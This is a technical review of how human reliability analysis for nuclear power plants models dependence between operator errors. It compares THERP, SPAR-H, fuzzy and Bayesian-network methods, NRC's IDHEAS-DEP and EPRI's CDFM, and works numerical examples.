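The joint HEP varies by a factor of 100, and the meaning of "close" alone accounts for a factor of almost seven. Zero dependence is hard to defend here without the intervening success. Whaley and Kelly say that information breaks dependence only if the crew believes it, and they suggest that the crew may have missed the leak because it disbelieved the falling level on its instruments. Some crews that disbelieved the level would also explain away the pump alarms. If the table puts the conditional HEP at 1, it errs in the other direction, because that would mean no crew ever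 responds to the alarms.

### What the NRC recommends

In its 2005 guide to good practice in HRA, NUREG-1792, the NRC asks analysts to account for dependence but does not prescribe a method. It wants a team with several kinds of expertise to talk through accidents with operators and trainers, and to watch simulator exercises where needed. For errors made before an upset, the main concern is that a common factor could cause similar errors in similar systems. The NRC advises analysts to model actions that affect redundant equipment even when signals or checks would otherwise justify leaving them out.

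The guide also allows shortcuts. In a first rough calculation for actions after an upset, no single HEP may be lower than 0.1 and no joint HEP lower than 0.05. For two actions at 0.1, this implies a conditional HEP of at least 0.5, so the analyst starts near the high dependence level. If the analyst only needs to show that risk stays below a threshold, they may assume complete dependence everywhere and skip the dependence assessment. The NRC warns that rough analyses can miss weaknesses in a plant.

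A year later, NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, NUREG-1842, compared ten methods and tools with this guide, among them THERP, SPAR-H and the HRA Calculator. It responded to two frequent criticisms of HRA, that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that different methods make different assumptions, which can change the result. The NRC also warns against using a method for a purpose it does not suit. For example, some methods estimate an HEP only from the time available, so they are unsuitable by themselves for studying why people fail. This limitation also affects dependence, because an analyst who knows only that a crew ran out of time can't tell whether the reason for its delay will also affect the next action.

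### Conditions in place of causes

Whaley and Kelly's main objection to routine use of the SPAR-H table is that sharing a crew or a room does not cause errors. In their view, dependence between HFEs arises when operators misunderstand the situation and keep the same misunderstanding from one action to the next. They draw on research into how people make sense of events, in which a person fits new information into an existing understanding and changes it only when the mismatch is large enough. Crew, time, location and cues matter because they affect how long a misunderstanding lasts. A shift change, a phone call or even a restroom break can end it, but a wrong belief that the whole organisation shares can survive a long interval and a change of crew. This counts against two rules that He and colleagues propose, under which a long interval or a different crew can justify zero dependence.

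Whaley and Kelly argue that most pairs of HFEs are independent, so analysts should also assume independence unless they find a compelling reason not to, such as misleading instruments or an accident that resembles a familiar one. Swain and Guttmann treated dependence as normal, but they were writing about small steps such as turning switches, and an HFE covers many such steps. The type of the first error also matters. According to Whaley and Kelly, a crew that understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to fail at the next action, though this doesn't hold if similar labels cause slips at both actions. They would account for the labels by raising both basic HEPs, and they warn that analysts who have already raised HEPs for stress, time pressure or complexity should not count the same influence again as dependence.

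Simulator results suggest that analysts can overestimate dependence. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform, and the organisers compared the predictions with simulator runs. He and colleagues describe a scenario in which the steam generators lose their water supply and the crew must start "feed and bleed", which cools the reactor by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. Every crew that failed to start it before the steam generators dried out did start it before core damage. By then the crews had more time to think, fewer competing tasks, and a flat level reading that revealed a faulty instrument. Most teams had used a THERP-based model, and most of their conditional human error probabilities (the estimated chances of failing again after the first failure) were above the confidence bounds from the simulator.

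The organisers concluded that analysts should study how the plant and the information from it change over time, and rely less on static conditions such as whether the crew is the same. PRAs do not usually include this scenario, as He and colleagues point out, so it can't show how often the rules are too pessimistic. But it is an example of a crew failing, learning more and recovering, which the SPAR-H table barely represents. The organisers' approach is better, but it needs more information than a PRA normally has. To judge whether a misunderstanding carries over, the analyst must know why the first action failed. Whaley and Kelly acknowledge that analysts have this information when they review a real event, but probably not when they build the basic model of a plant.

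### Order and timing of the analysis

The calculation also requires a fixed order of actions. *Direct fault-tree modeling of human failure event dependency in probabilistic safety assessment* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2023) takes the order from the emergency procedures, but a real crew may return to an earlier step or work on two tasks at once. The choice of order can matter more than the dependence level. In the example with HEPs of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01, swapping the first two actions while keeping high dependence for the first link and low for the second reduces the joint HEP from 0.0003 to 0.000003.

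Analysts normally add dependence after the software has generated the cut sets. Besides the truncation problem, Kim and colleagues point out that the substituted events do not exist in the fault tree, so the software can't display how such a cut set leads to the accident. They instead build the dependence into the tree, so that the later HEP takes its higher value wherever the earlier action has failed. Jung and colleagues add a single event for each combination of errors and give it the joint HEP from the start. Both methods keep important cut sets from being truncated, but the analyst must still judge the dependence levels beforehand.

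### The case for simple rules

Analysts cannot interview operators about each of the 24,331 combinations. The HRA Calculator automatically applies its rules to all of them and ranks them by their possible effect on risk. It also links each one to its cut sets, so that the analyst can examine the important ones in detail. A reviewer can trace a dependence level back to a few answers and dispute any of them. He et al. found no complete theory of dependence between actions in the same accident, and they consider a consistent, well-documented approach the sensible course. They also report that analysts sometimes assume a high level only because they have no rule or theory to justify a lower one.

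This caution applies only to the pairs that analysts examine. Of the 16 nuclear plants and technical organisations that He and colleagues surveyed, 15 modelled dependence between actions after an upset. Only half modelled it between maintenance errors in the redundant parts of one safety function, such as the two forgotten valves in the feedwater example, and only one modelled it between an error before the upset and an error after it. A PRA can therefore overstate the link between two control-room actions while treating two maintenance errors as independent. A plant that uses the results to decide what to fix first may then focus on the control room and leave the valve tests unchanged.

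## Can graded scales or Bayesian networks replace the five levels?

The SPAR-H and EPRI rules both assign one of THERP's five levels, so changing one answer can make the conditional HEP several times higher. Some researchers object to the mathematics behind the levels. Others have tried to replace them with graded ratings, or with models of why errors occur together.

### How far two errors can overlap

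Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that complete dependence can break the laws of probability. Suppose one action fails in 10% of runs and the next action fails in 1%. Even if the second action fails only in runs where the first has failed, it fails in only a tenth of those runs. Its conditional HEP is therefore at most 0.1, but complete dependence sets it to 1.

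If two actions fail with overall probabilities *p* and *q*, their joint HEP is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and at least *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that is negative. Dividing these limits by *p* gives the limits for the conditional HEP of the second action. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, at least 10% of runs must contain both failures, so the conditional HEP is at least 0.2. For the rare errors in a PRA, the lower limit is almost always zero, which allows negative dependence. THERP omits this kind of dependence. Herberger and Boring give the example of an operator who fails to start pump A and is then more likely to start pump B correctly.

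They propose new equations that stay within the limits. The conditional HEP starts at *q* and moves an eighth, a quarter or half of the way to the upper limit for low, intermediate and high positive dependence. For negative dependence it moves towards the lower limit by the same fractions. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, the conditional HEPs are:

| Level | THERP | New equations, positive | New equations, negative |
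|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Moderate or intermediate | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| High | 0.505 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Complete or maximum | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The new equations also give the same joint HEP whichever action comes first, which is 0.0055 at the high dependence level. THERP gives 0.0505 if the less reliable action comes first and 0.0055 if it comes second.

The objection holds only if the 1% is the second action's overall failure rate. If it is a basic HEP in THERP's sense, meaning the probability of failing the task in isolation, THERP does not violate the laws of probability. Herberger and Boring also offer a proof that THERP contradicts Bayes' theorem unless the two HEPs are equal, but the proof applies the THERP formula in both directions. Swain and Guttmann use the formula only from the earlier action to the later one.

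The new fractions are no better supported by data than the old ones. For two equally reliable actions the upper limit is 1, so low dependence now moves the conditional HEP an eighth of the way to certain failure instead of a twentieth. With two HEPs of 0.003, this raises the conditional HEP from 0.053 to 0.128. An analyst who adopts the equations to avoid impossible values will therefore also get higher estimates for many ordinary pairs of actions.

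### Fuzzy rules

The limits do not help an analyst decide where a pair of actions falls between them. Between 2007 and 2010, a group in Milan and at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland developed a system for this using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, an interval of 15 minutes might count as "close" to a degree of 0.8 and as "neither close nor wide" to a degree of 0.2. A small change in the interval then shifts these degrees slightly rather than switching the answer from yes to no.

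*Sensitivity analysis of a fuzzy expert system for modelling dependencies* (Zio, Baraldi and colleagues, 2007) describes a method in which the analyst rates four factors on scales from 0 to 1: closeness in time, and the similarity of the cues, the goals and the people. Each scale has reference points, such as "same team" for people, and the analyst can mark either a point or a range. The software converts each rating into the degrees to which labels such as "none", "low" and "high" apply. It then applies rules such as "if the cues have no similarity and the goals have none, the tasks are unrelated". Each rule gets the lowest degree among its conditions, and each dependence level gets the highest degree among the rules that lead to it.

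*Comparing the Treatment of Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks and Fuzzy Expert Systems* (Baraldi, Podofillini and colleagues, 2015) works through a case in which a reactor fails to shut down automatically. The crew injects boron to stop the reaction and must block a system that would lower the pressure. If they fail to block it, low-pressure pumps start, and they have about 15 minutes to limit the flow before the water dilutes the boron. The same team performs both actions for the same purpose, but the cues are largely different. The four rules that apply give low dependence a degree of 0.8, moderate 0.2 and zero 0.15. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

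The SPAR-H table would give complete dependence for this pair if both actions take place in the control room and 15 minutes counts as close in time. The results differ mainly because the two methods' rules consider different factors. In the fuzzy system, two tasks that share neither cues nor goals have zero dependence, even if the same people perform them minutes apart.

To obtain a conditional HEP, the software assigns each level a range of values centred on THERP's figure and combines the ranges according to their degrees. In an example with a basic HEP of 0.001 and a degree of 0.89 for low dependence, Baraldi and colleagues get 0.05. This is THERP's value for low dependence, so the analyst would have got the same figure by choosing "low" at the start. Their conversion takes the middle of the values with the highest degree, so the level with the highest degree determines the result and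 the degrees of the other levels have almost no effect. Other conversions could preserve the gradation. The software's output does retain the spread of possible values, which runs from 0.0004 to 0.93 in this example.

Methods that use evidence theory let an analyst place, for example, 0.6 of their belief on low dependence and the other 0.4 on "low or moderate", without dividing that 0.4 between the two levels. Su et al., in *Dependence assessment in human reliability analysis using evidence theory and AHP*, combine this with a procedure in which experts weight the factors. Zhao and Deng (2019) propose a related method that puts more emphasis on differences between the people who perform the tasks. Analysts can record their uncertainty more accurately with these methods than with a single level, but the weights and ratings are still judgments.

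### Dependence through a shared cause

A fuzzy rating describes how similar two actions are, but it doesn't model how one failure makes another more likely. In *Dependency definitions for quantitative human reliability analysis*, Paglioni and Groth (2022) hold that analysts must understand how failure events and their causal factors depend on one another before they can quantify either. A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

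In a small example with invented numbers, a crew has a wrong picture of the plant's state 2% of the time. Each of its actions fails with a probability of 0.5 if the picture is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The actions have no other influence on one another. Before anything happens, the HEP of each action is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.02. If the first action fails, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the picture is wrong, 0.01/0.0198, or about 51%. The HEP of the next action rises with it:

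| What the crew has done so far | Probability that its picture is wrong | HEP of the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.020 |
| One success | 1% | 0.015 |
| One failure | 51% | 0.26 |
| Two failures | 98% | 0.49 |
| One failure, then one success | 34% | 0.18 |

Nobody has chosen a dependence level here. The HEP is 0.24 higher after a failure than after a success, which puts the dependence between THERP's moderate and high levels. All the figures come from one consistent set of probabilities, so they can't exceed the limits that Herberger and Boring describe. For the last two rows, a THERP chain with the same link would instead give 0.26 after two failures and 0.015 after a failure and a success. The EPRI rule about an intervening success would leave out most of the remaining risk in the last row.

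The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the tables. If misunderstanding the situation makes an action fail 90% of the time instead of 50%, the HEP after one failure is 0.59 instead of 0.26.

### Phoenix

Phoenix, an HRA method from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), uses Bayesian networks for the whole analysis. The analyst breaks an HFE into critical tasks and then into specific ways to fail, such as misinterpreting a procedure. The network links these failures to factors such as stress, procedures and team effectiveness. The analyst's answers to a questionnaire about working conditions determine the probability that each factor is degraded. To assess dependence, the analyst enters the failure of the earlier task as evidence. The software updates the probabilities of the factors that both tasks share and recalculates the later task's HEP.

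Nishiono, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Within Human Failure Events for Nuclear Power Plant*, compare Phoenix with SPAR-H. In Phoenix, relying on procedures makes two tasks dependent only if they rely on the same procedure. Analysts using either method must document what the tasks have in common, but only Phoenix lets a reviewer trace the change in the HEP to a particular factor. Nishiono and colleagues relate SPAR-H's time and cues to stress and task load in Phoenix, but find no simple equivalents for SPAR-H's other conditions. They calculate no HEPs, so their comparison supports the claim that Phoenix is easier to trace but does not show whether it is accurate.

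In July 2026, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh published a numerical case in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*. They distinguish three kinds of dependence. Dependence is sequential if the crew needs to perform the later action only after a certain outcome of the earlier one. It is static if the same factor, such as a confusing procedure, affects both actions, and a failure is evidence that the factor is degraded. It is dynamic if the failure itself changes a factor, for example by raising stress.

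Cheng and colleagues' case covers static dependence. After a total loss of AC power, three operators must follow a procedure and then open steam relief valves by hand. The initial probability of degraded stress is 0.333, and that of degraded team effectiveness is 0.438. When the operators communicate correctly while following the procedure, these fall to 0.323 and 0.430, and the HEP for operating the wrong component falls from 0.000457 to 0.000447, about 2%. Cheng and colleagues present this as evidence that dependence can reduce an HEP. The direction is right, but they divide by 1 where Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the probability of correct communication, 0.987. The corrected probabilities are 0.327 and 0.436, which would reduce the HEP by only about 1%.

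Their table also limits how strong the dependence could be after a failure, which they do not calculate. Miscommunication has a probability of 0.035 when both factors are degraded and 0.0128 on average. Observing a miscommunication therefore makes that combination 2.75 times as likely, a larger increase than for any other combination. If the actions are linked only through these two factors, the HEP for the wrong component can rise at most 2.75-fold, to about 0.0013. THERP's low dependence would give 0.05, about 40 times as high. Dynamic effects could narrow the gap, but a reviewer who sees only the two results might not realise how far apart the assumptions are. In the invented example, one failure raised the next HEP 13-fold because a wrong picture was rare and very harmful. In the UCLA case, degraded stress and teamwork are common and rarely lead to miscommunication, so one failure is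 only weak evidence of them.

### Where the numbers come from

Baraldi and colleagues show how much the result can depend on how analysts fill in the tables. Experts need to supply only 24 of their fuzzy system's 100 rules, and a procedure interpolates the rest. They built a Bayesian network from the same 24 relationships but filled the gaps with a different procedure. In the boron case, the network gave a result one dependence level higher than the fuzzy system did. For a basic HEP of 0.001, a step from low to moderate dependence raises the conditional HEP from 0.05 to 0.14. The 24 relationships were also provisional, because Zio and Baraldi (2009), in *A fuzzy set-based approach for modeling dependence among human errors*, tested the system on a working model and did not conduct an actual elicitation with experts.

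When Baraldi and colleagues copied all the fuzzy rules into the network, the two systems agreed closely for precise ratings but diverged for vague ones. In a case with wide ranges for three of the four factors, the fuzzy system gave low, moderate and high dependence the full degree of 1, while the network gave low and moderate the highest probabilities. A cautious analyst would therefore choose high dependence with the fuzzy system and moderate with the network. Baraldi and colleagues prefer the network when the analyst can put probabilities on the ratings, since its output fits directly into a PRA. They acknowledge that no data exist to validate either system.

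This helps explain why the five levels remain in use. Hamza (2024) writes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that the nuclear industry has not yet adopted any of the newer approaches to dependence. A network requires far more input than the four SPAR-H questions, and a plant model can contain thousands of combinations of human failure events. The extra work is hard to justify for a routine PRA as long as the network's probability tables are based on the same kind of judgment as THERP's levels.

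The long-term case for Bayesian networks is stronger because researchers could measure the quantities in their tables. A simulator study could record how often crews who misunderstand the plant's state fail a given action, even if it observed too few double failures to estimate a dependence level directly. In *Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis* (2024), Paglioni and Groth develop building blocks for such models. They have also published an algorithm that combines these building blocks with data from SACADA, the NRC's database of operator performance in simulator training.

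## Can dependence be modelled through a shared cause?

Two US methods, like Bayesian networks, start from the reasons a second action would fail, but they need less input. The NRC published IDHEAS-DEP in 2021, mainly for its own staff. EPRI completed Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) in 2025 to improve on the decision tree in its HRA Calculator.

### How one failure changes the next action

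*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) divides the analysis of a pair of HFEs into three steps. In the first, predetermination, the analyst looks for five relationships between the two actions: the same function or system, closeness in time, the same people, the same location, and the same procedure. If none of these applies, the actions are independent. Dependence is complete if a flaw in a shared procedure probably caused the first failure and there is no opportunity to recover from it before the second action. All other pairs need further analysis, including pairs with the same crew, time and location, which would be completely dependent under the SPAR-H table.

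The second step, screening, gives a quick estimate. For each relationship, Kichline and colleagues list effects that the first failure could have on the second action, along with reasons for dismissing them. The analyst rates each remaining effect as low, medium or high, and chooses high if there is too little information to decide. The table shows seven of the eleven effects and their values:

| Relationship | Effect on the second action | Low | Medium | High |
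|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same function or system | Unfamiliar situation or wrong picture of it | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Same function or system | Harder task or less trusted information | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Close in time | Masked or forgotten cue | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Same people | Wrong picture that the crew shares | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Same people | Fatigue, time pressure or two tasks at once | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
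| Same location | Heat, noise, smoke or poor access | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Same procedure | Confusing or misread procedure | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A separate scale covers the effect of time on the second action. If the first failure leaves less time than the second action requires, the second action fails. If it leaves more than four times the required time, the effect on the second action is negligible.

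With *k* as the basic HEP of the second action and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on as the values of the effects, the conditional HEP is:

1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…

For a single effect this equals *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*, which is THERP's formula with *d* as the degree of dependence. The NRC therefore keeps THERP's arithmetic but lets the analyst build the degree of dependence from specific effects, so a reviewer can see which effect matters most.

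In the shutdown leak that Whaley and Kelly analysed, the crew fails to recognise a loss of water and then fails to inject more in the 70 minutes left. The two actions are related by "same function" and "same people". If the analyst rates the effect of the crew's wrong picture of the situation as high under both relationships, ignores the smaller effects and uses a basic HEP of 0.01, the conditional HEP is 0.51. An analyst who accepts the pump alarms as a new and different cue can dismiss the effect under "same function", which lowers the conditional HEP to 0.31. Under "same people", new cues justify dismissing the effect only if additional people are there to notice them and have enough time. If the analyst can dismiss the effect there too, the conditional HEP returns to 0.01.

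The two values of 0.3 in this example represent the same misunderstanding, but the formula combines them as if they were separate causes. Kichline and colleagues provide a summary table to help analysts avoid double-counting, but they give no rule for deciding when two entries are the same effect.

Kichline and colleagues also analyse an event that should make analysts cautious about relying on additional people. In August 2020, twelve people were in a control room during a reactor startup, including two assistant operations managers and the site vice president. An operator withdrew control rods continuously for 45 seconds. For the last 25 of those seconds, the reactor's power rose faster than the procedure allowed, and nobody noticed before the automatic shutdown. Kichline and colleagues expect that, if the automatic shutdown had failed, the crew would probably have corrected their misunderstanding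 after later signals. This is plausible because 45 seconds is a short time, but having twelve people in the room did not help at first.

The third step replaces the screening values with a full recalculation of the second action's HEP. The analyst uses the method in NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which divides an action into detecting information, understanding it, deciding, carrying out the decision and coordinating between teams. An error can occur in any of these, and 20 factors, such as training and task complexity, affect the probability of failure. For example, if the first failure leaves the instruments giving conflicting readings, the analyst adds conflicting information as a factor in understanding the situation. The software then recalculates the HEP as it would for a single action, including the chance that time runs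 out.

### Causes that were there before the first failure

Kichline and colleagues tell analysts to count only changes that the first failure causes, and to exclude conditions that would have existed without it. This works when one error causes the next, but not when the errors share a cause. In the leak, the crew's misunderstanding probably came before the first failure and caused it, so an analyst who followed the instruction literally would exclude the misunderstanding.

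The exclusion is harmless if the analyst has already raised both basic HEPs for the condition. But if the basic HEPs are averages over all crews, the first failure is evidence that this crew misunderstands the situation, as in the invented example of the previous section. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) come closer to this view in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*. They define cognitive dependence with the expectation that the cognitive reason for the first failure will also affect the second action. Analysts should follow that definition, because otherwise the method omits the kind of dependence that Whaley and Kelly consider most important.

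The screening values also rest on judgment. Eight experienced analysts from the NRC and EPRI tried the approach on six examples, and the project team then agreed on the values by discussion. The team started from the error probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA, which draw on human error data but describe single actions rather than pairs. Many of the factors are multipliers, and the team converted them by assuming an HEP of 0.001. A factor that makes errors five times as likely therefore has a value of 0.005. For an action with a basic HEP of 0.01, such a factor should raise the HEP to 0.05, but the screening formula gives only 0.015. Kichline and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may underestimate dependence for difficult actions, but argue that these actions will usually receive a medium or high rating anyway.

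### Stress that outlasts a success

In IDHEAS-DEP, as in the EPRI tree, a success between two failures ends the dependence, but only if it is relevant. For example, restoring power elsewhere in the plant may not correct a misunderstanding in the control room.

In *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022) define dependence as the effect of one action's performance factors on those of later actions. The group, from Idaho National Laboratory (INL) and a South Korean university, argues that some influences continue whether or not the crew succeeds. For example, a crew can complete a difficult task correctly and still be stressed and tired when it begins the next one. An analyst who looks only at combinations of failures in cut sets will miss this.

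Ahn and colleagues apply the idea to a 2002 accident at the Hanul nuclear plant in South Korea, in which a steam generator tube ruptured. They model five actions, and the stress from each peaks an hour after the action starts and disappears three hours after it ends. Fatigue grows with hours on duty and resets at a shift change. The fifth action begins about ten hours into the event, by which time the stress from the first four has disappeared. The example demonstrates the calculation but does not test it, because Ahn and colleagues assumed some of the durations and, for lack of information, assumed dependence between every pair of actions.

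The influence they describe is real enough to model, but it differs from dependence in THERP's sense. If a task raises stress equally whether it succeeds or fails, the next action has the same HEP in both cases, and the degree of dependence is zero. The joint HEP still rises because the second action has become harder, but probably much less than under THERP. The stress multipliers in the example reach about 2 and the fatigue multiplier cannot exceed 5, so together they could raise an HEP of 0.001 to about 0.01. THERP's low dependence would raise it to 0.05.

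### One event for a whole group

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version of CDFM, which EPRI published as report 3002032023. EPRI's analysts wanted to avoid working through thousands of combinations, so in CDFM the analyst groups the HFEs before the software generates any cut sets. For each group, the analyst adds to the PRA a *dependent combination event*, which represents the failure of every action in the group through one or more shared mechanisms.

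Most groups contain actions that serve the same safety function, such as keeping the reactor supplied with water. The analyst can find these groups by reading the event trees or by sorting a list of all the HFEs. Other groups contain actions on a support system, such as the service water that cools equipment throughout the plant. Those actions can have very different consequences, but they often rely on the same procedures.

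The analyst then writes a narrative of how one failure would defeat all the actions in the group. If no convincing narrative connects them, the analyst must revise the group. The narrative can also suggest a remedy, such as better training or a clearer procedure. Groups must be independent of each other, so the analyst compares their narratives and may merge groups that share a cause. Reasons for treating groups as independent include a change of crew, a different goal, a different phase of the accident and a successful action between them.

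The structure of the fault tree comes from the treatment of common-cause failure in equipment. Two standby pumps can each fail for their own reasons, or a maintenance team can put the wrong oil in both. The model has one event for each pump's own failure and a single event for the oil, which disables both pumps. CDFM treats operator actions in the same way. Each action fails if its own HFE occurs or if the dependent combination event occurs. With *c* as the probability of the shared event and *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the probabilities of the separate failures, the joint HEP of two actions is:

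*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*₁*p*₂

The order of the actions makes no difference, unlike in THERP. The shared event is in the tree from the beginning, which avoids the truncation problem. EPRI's register, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, lists a second new method with a similar structure, All Credible Dependency Combinations in Tree (June 2025). It also places joint HEPs directly in the fault tree.

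### Seven actions to protect the pump seals

Thornsbury and colleagues illustrate CDFM with the reactor coolant pumps, which circulate water through a pressurised-water reactor. Seals around the pump shafts keep the water in and need constant cooling. Charging pumps inject water through the seals, and a separate cooling system removes heat at a part called the thermal barrier. If both forms of cooling stop, the operators have to switch off the reactor coolant pumps before the seals start to leak badly.

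The analysts sorted the plant's HFEs into categories and found seven that belonged in the group. The cognitive failure probability below is the chance that the crew fails to recognise that the action is needed or fails to decide on it. The total HEP also includes mistakes in carrying out the action.

| Action | Time window, minutes | Cognitive failure probability | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off reactor coolant pumps, late | 30 | 0.00014 | 0.00057 |
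| Start cooling tower fan | 30 | 0.00044 | 0.00093 |
| Switch off reactor coolant pumps, early | 16 | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Start standby pump for component cooling | 13 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Start alternative charging pump | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Switch charging pump to another water tank | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Open alternative charging path | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

The cooling tower fan is an awkward member of the group. It cools the service water and is connected to the seals only through a long chain of equipment. Thornsbury and colleagues include it because its time window fits and they found no other group where it more obviously belonged.

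CDFM has two ways to calculate the probability of the shared event. In the first, the analyst uses the lowest cognitive failure probability in the group, here 0.00014. This is the upper limit on overlapping errors, since the seven actions cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. By using the limit itself, the analyst assumes that whenever the crew fails to decide on the late switch-off, it also fails to decide on the other six actions. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend this approach when the cognitive failure probabilities are within about a factor of ten of each other, but here they differ by a factor of almost 200.

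In the second approach, analysts quantify the shared failure with the same method they use for the individual HFEs. For this plant, the method consists of eight decision trees, which cover causes such as missing data, inattention and skipped steps, and a calculation of whether the crew will decide in time. The analysts ask whether each cause could affect all seven actions. The actions have no instruments or procedural step in common, several alarms would draw attention to the seals, and deciding takes a couple of the 17 minutes available on average. The analysts conclude that every cause is negligible or inapplicable, which leaves the group with almost no dependence.

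### Wrong priorities

Thornsbury and colleagues add a failure mode that the decision trees do not cover, in which the crew misjudges the situation and concentrates on something else. They recommend including it whenever the other causes give a negligible result, because it can affect any combination of actions. An earlier EPRI guide implied a value as low as 0.00001 for groups with more than an hour for recovery. Thornsbury and colleagues raise this to 0.00005 because the uncertainty is large. With less than an hour, an emergency team or extra crew may not arrive in time to help. Analysts usually credit such help with a tenfold reduction in risk, so the short-term value is ten times higher, at 0.0005.

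The seal group is short-term, so its probability under the second approach is 0.0005. That figure depends only on the judgment that other causes are negligible and the fact that less than an hour is available. It uses no other information about the seals, the seven actions or this crew's training, so any other short-term group whose other causes are judged negligible would get the same value.

Thornsbury and colleagues note that the two results, 0.00014 and 0.0005, have the same order of magnitude. That agreement is weak support for either value. They defend the lower value by arguing that its only cognitive cause, skipping a procedural step, resembles a crew having the wrong priorities. Under the second approach, they had ruled out skipped steps because the seven actions share no steps. They leave the final choice to a comparison with other groups and to plant experience, such as the fire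 at H. B. Robinson, where the crew neglected seal cooling. Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026) choose 0.0005 in their conference slides, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology*.

The slides also compare this value with the result of the older EPRI approach, which would assign high or complete dependence because the actions occur within minutes of each other in the same control room. Under that approach, the joint HEP would range from 0.000465 to 0.017, depending on which action came first. The new value is near the bottom of that range.

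Much of the difference comes from how the two methods treat a failure of an unreliable action. Under CDFM, if the analyst keeps the total HEPs for the separate failures, a crew that fails to start the cooling tower fan has a 35% chance of also failing the early switch-off. A crew that fails to start the alternative charging pump has only a 1.6% chance. Assuming high dependence gives 50% in both cases. CDFM is more reasonable here, because crews often miss a ten-minute deadline for reasons unrelated to their priorities.

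But the method can miss causes that affect only part of a group. The three ten-minute actions have high HEPs because time is short, and a crew that is slow at one will probably be slow at another. If a cut set contained two of them and no easier action, CDFM would give a joint HEP of 0.0017. Assuming high dependence would give 0.018, about ten times as much. A shared event that covers all seven actions cannot represent slowness that causes only the ten-minute actions to fail. To represent it, the analyst would need a smaller group with its own narrative, and that group would overlap with the first.

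### Peer review and remaining judgments

Independent reviewers examined CDFM in April 2026, according to Thornsbury and colleagues, or in March, according to the slides. They found no fundamental flaw and judged that the method applies to all types of hazard and all plant operating modes, but they made 11 findings. The main one is that identifying the groups, the most novel part of the method, needs more documentation of its technical basis. The reviewers also asked for more testing and guidance on hazards such as earthquakes. EPRI's register still listed the findings as open in July 2026. Gunter and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as ready for industry adoption. Two utilities are testing it in 2026, and reviews of those trials should follow in 2027.

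Neither account of the review mentions a comparison with observed joint failures, so the review supports the method's logic more than its numbers. The grouping deserves the extra attention because moving an action from one group to another changes which failures can occur together.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the groups are independent. Thornsbury and colleagues list different goals as a reason for independence, but a crew with the wrong priorities may neglect several safety functions at once. Two short-term groups with a probability of 0.0005 each have a joint probability of 0.00000025 if they are independent. If the same distraction always made both fail, the joint probability would be 0.0005, which is 2,000 times as high. CDFM sets a minimum for such combinations by adding a separate event for unanalysed dependence, so the calculated risk of losing both functions may depend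 mostly on the minimum the analyst chooses.

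## How small may the joint probability of several errors be?

Multiplying several HEPs soon gives a number too small to check against experience, even after a correction for dependence. For example, three independent actions with basic HEPs of 0.001 have a joint HEP of 10⁻⁹. If 400 reactors each had one upset a year that called for these actions, a crew at one of them would fail all three about once in 2.5 million years. With low dependence between the first two actions and moderate dependence between the last two, THERP's equations give 0.001 × 0.051 × 0.144, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 7,000 times as high, but the same 400 reactors would still average about 340 years between such failures.

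Many analysts therefore use a floor, the smallest joint HEP they will accept. A common floor is 10⁻⁵, which raises the independent result by a factor of 10,000 and the dependent one by about 40%.

### Causes outside the model

A calculated joint HEP covers only the causes of failure that the HRA method includes. Suppose the calculation gives 10⁻⁹, but something outside the method has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the crew from doing any of the actions. The real joint HEP is then about 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from the omitted cause. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes a floor as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of.

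Some omitted causes are well known. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) points out that a PRA normally assumes correct procedures, a realistic training simulator and a disciplined crew, and leaves out partial equipment failures and faults that merely distract people. It cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants. Most of the events involved 6 to 12 failures that were not significant individually. The most common included poor command and control, inadequate maintenance and known faults that nobody had corrected. The review is good evidence that such causes exist, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to make a whole series of operator actions fail.

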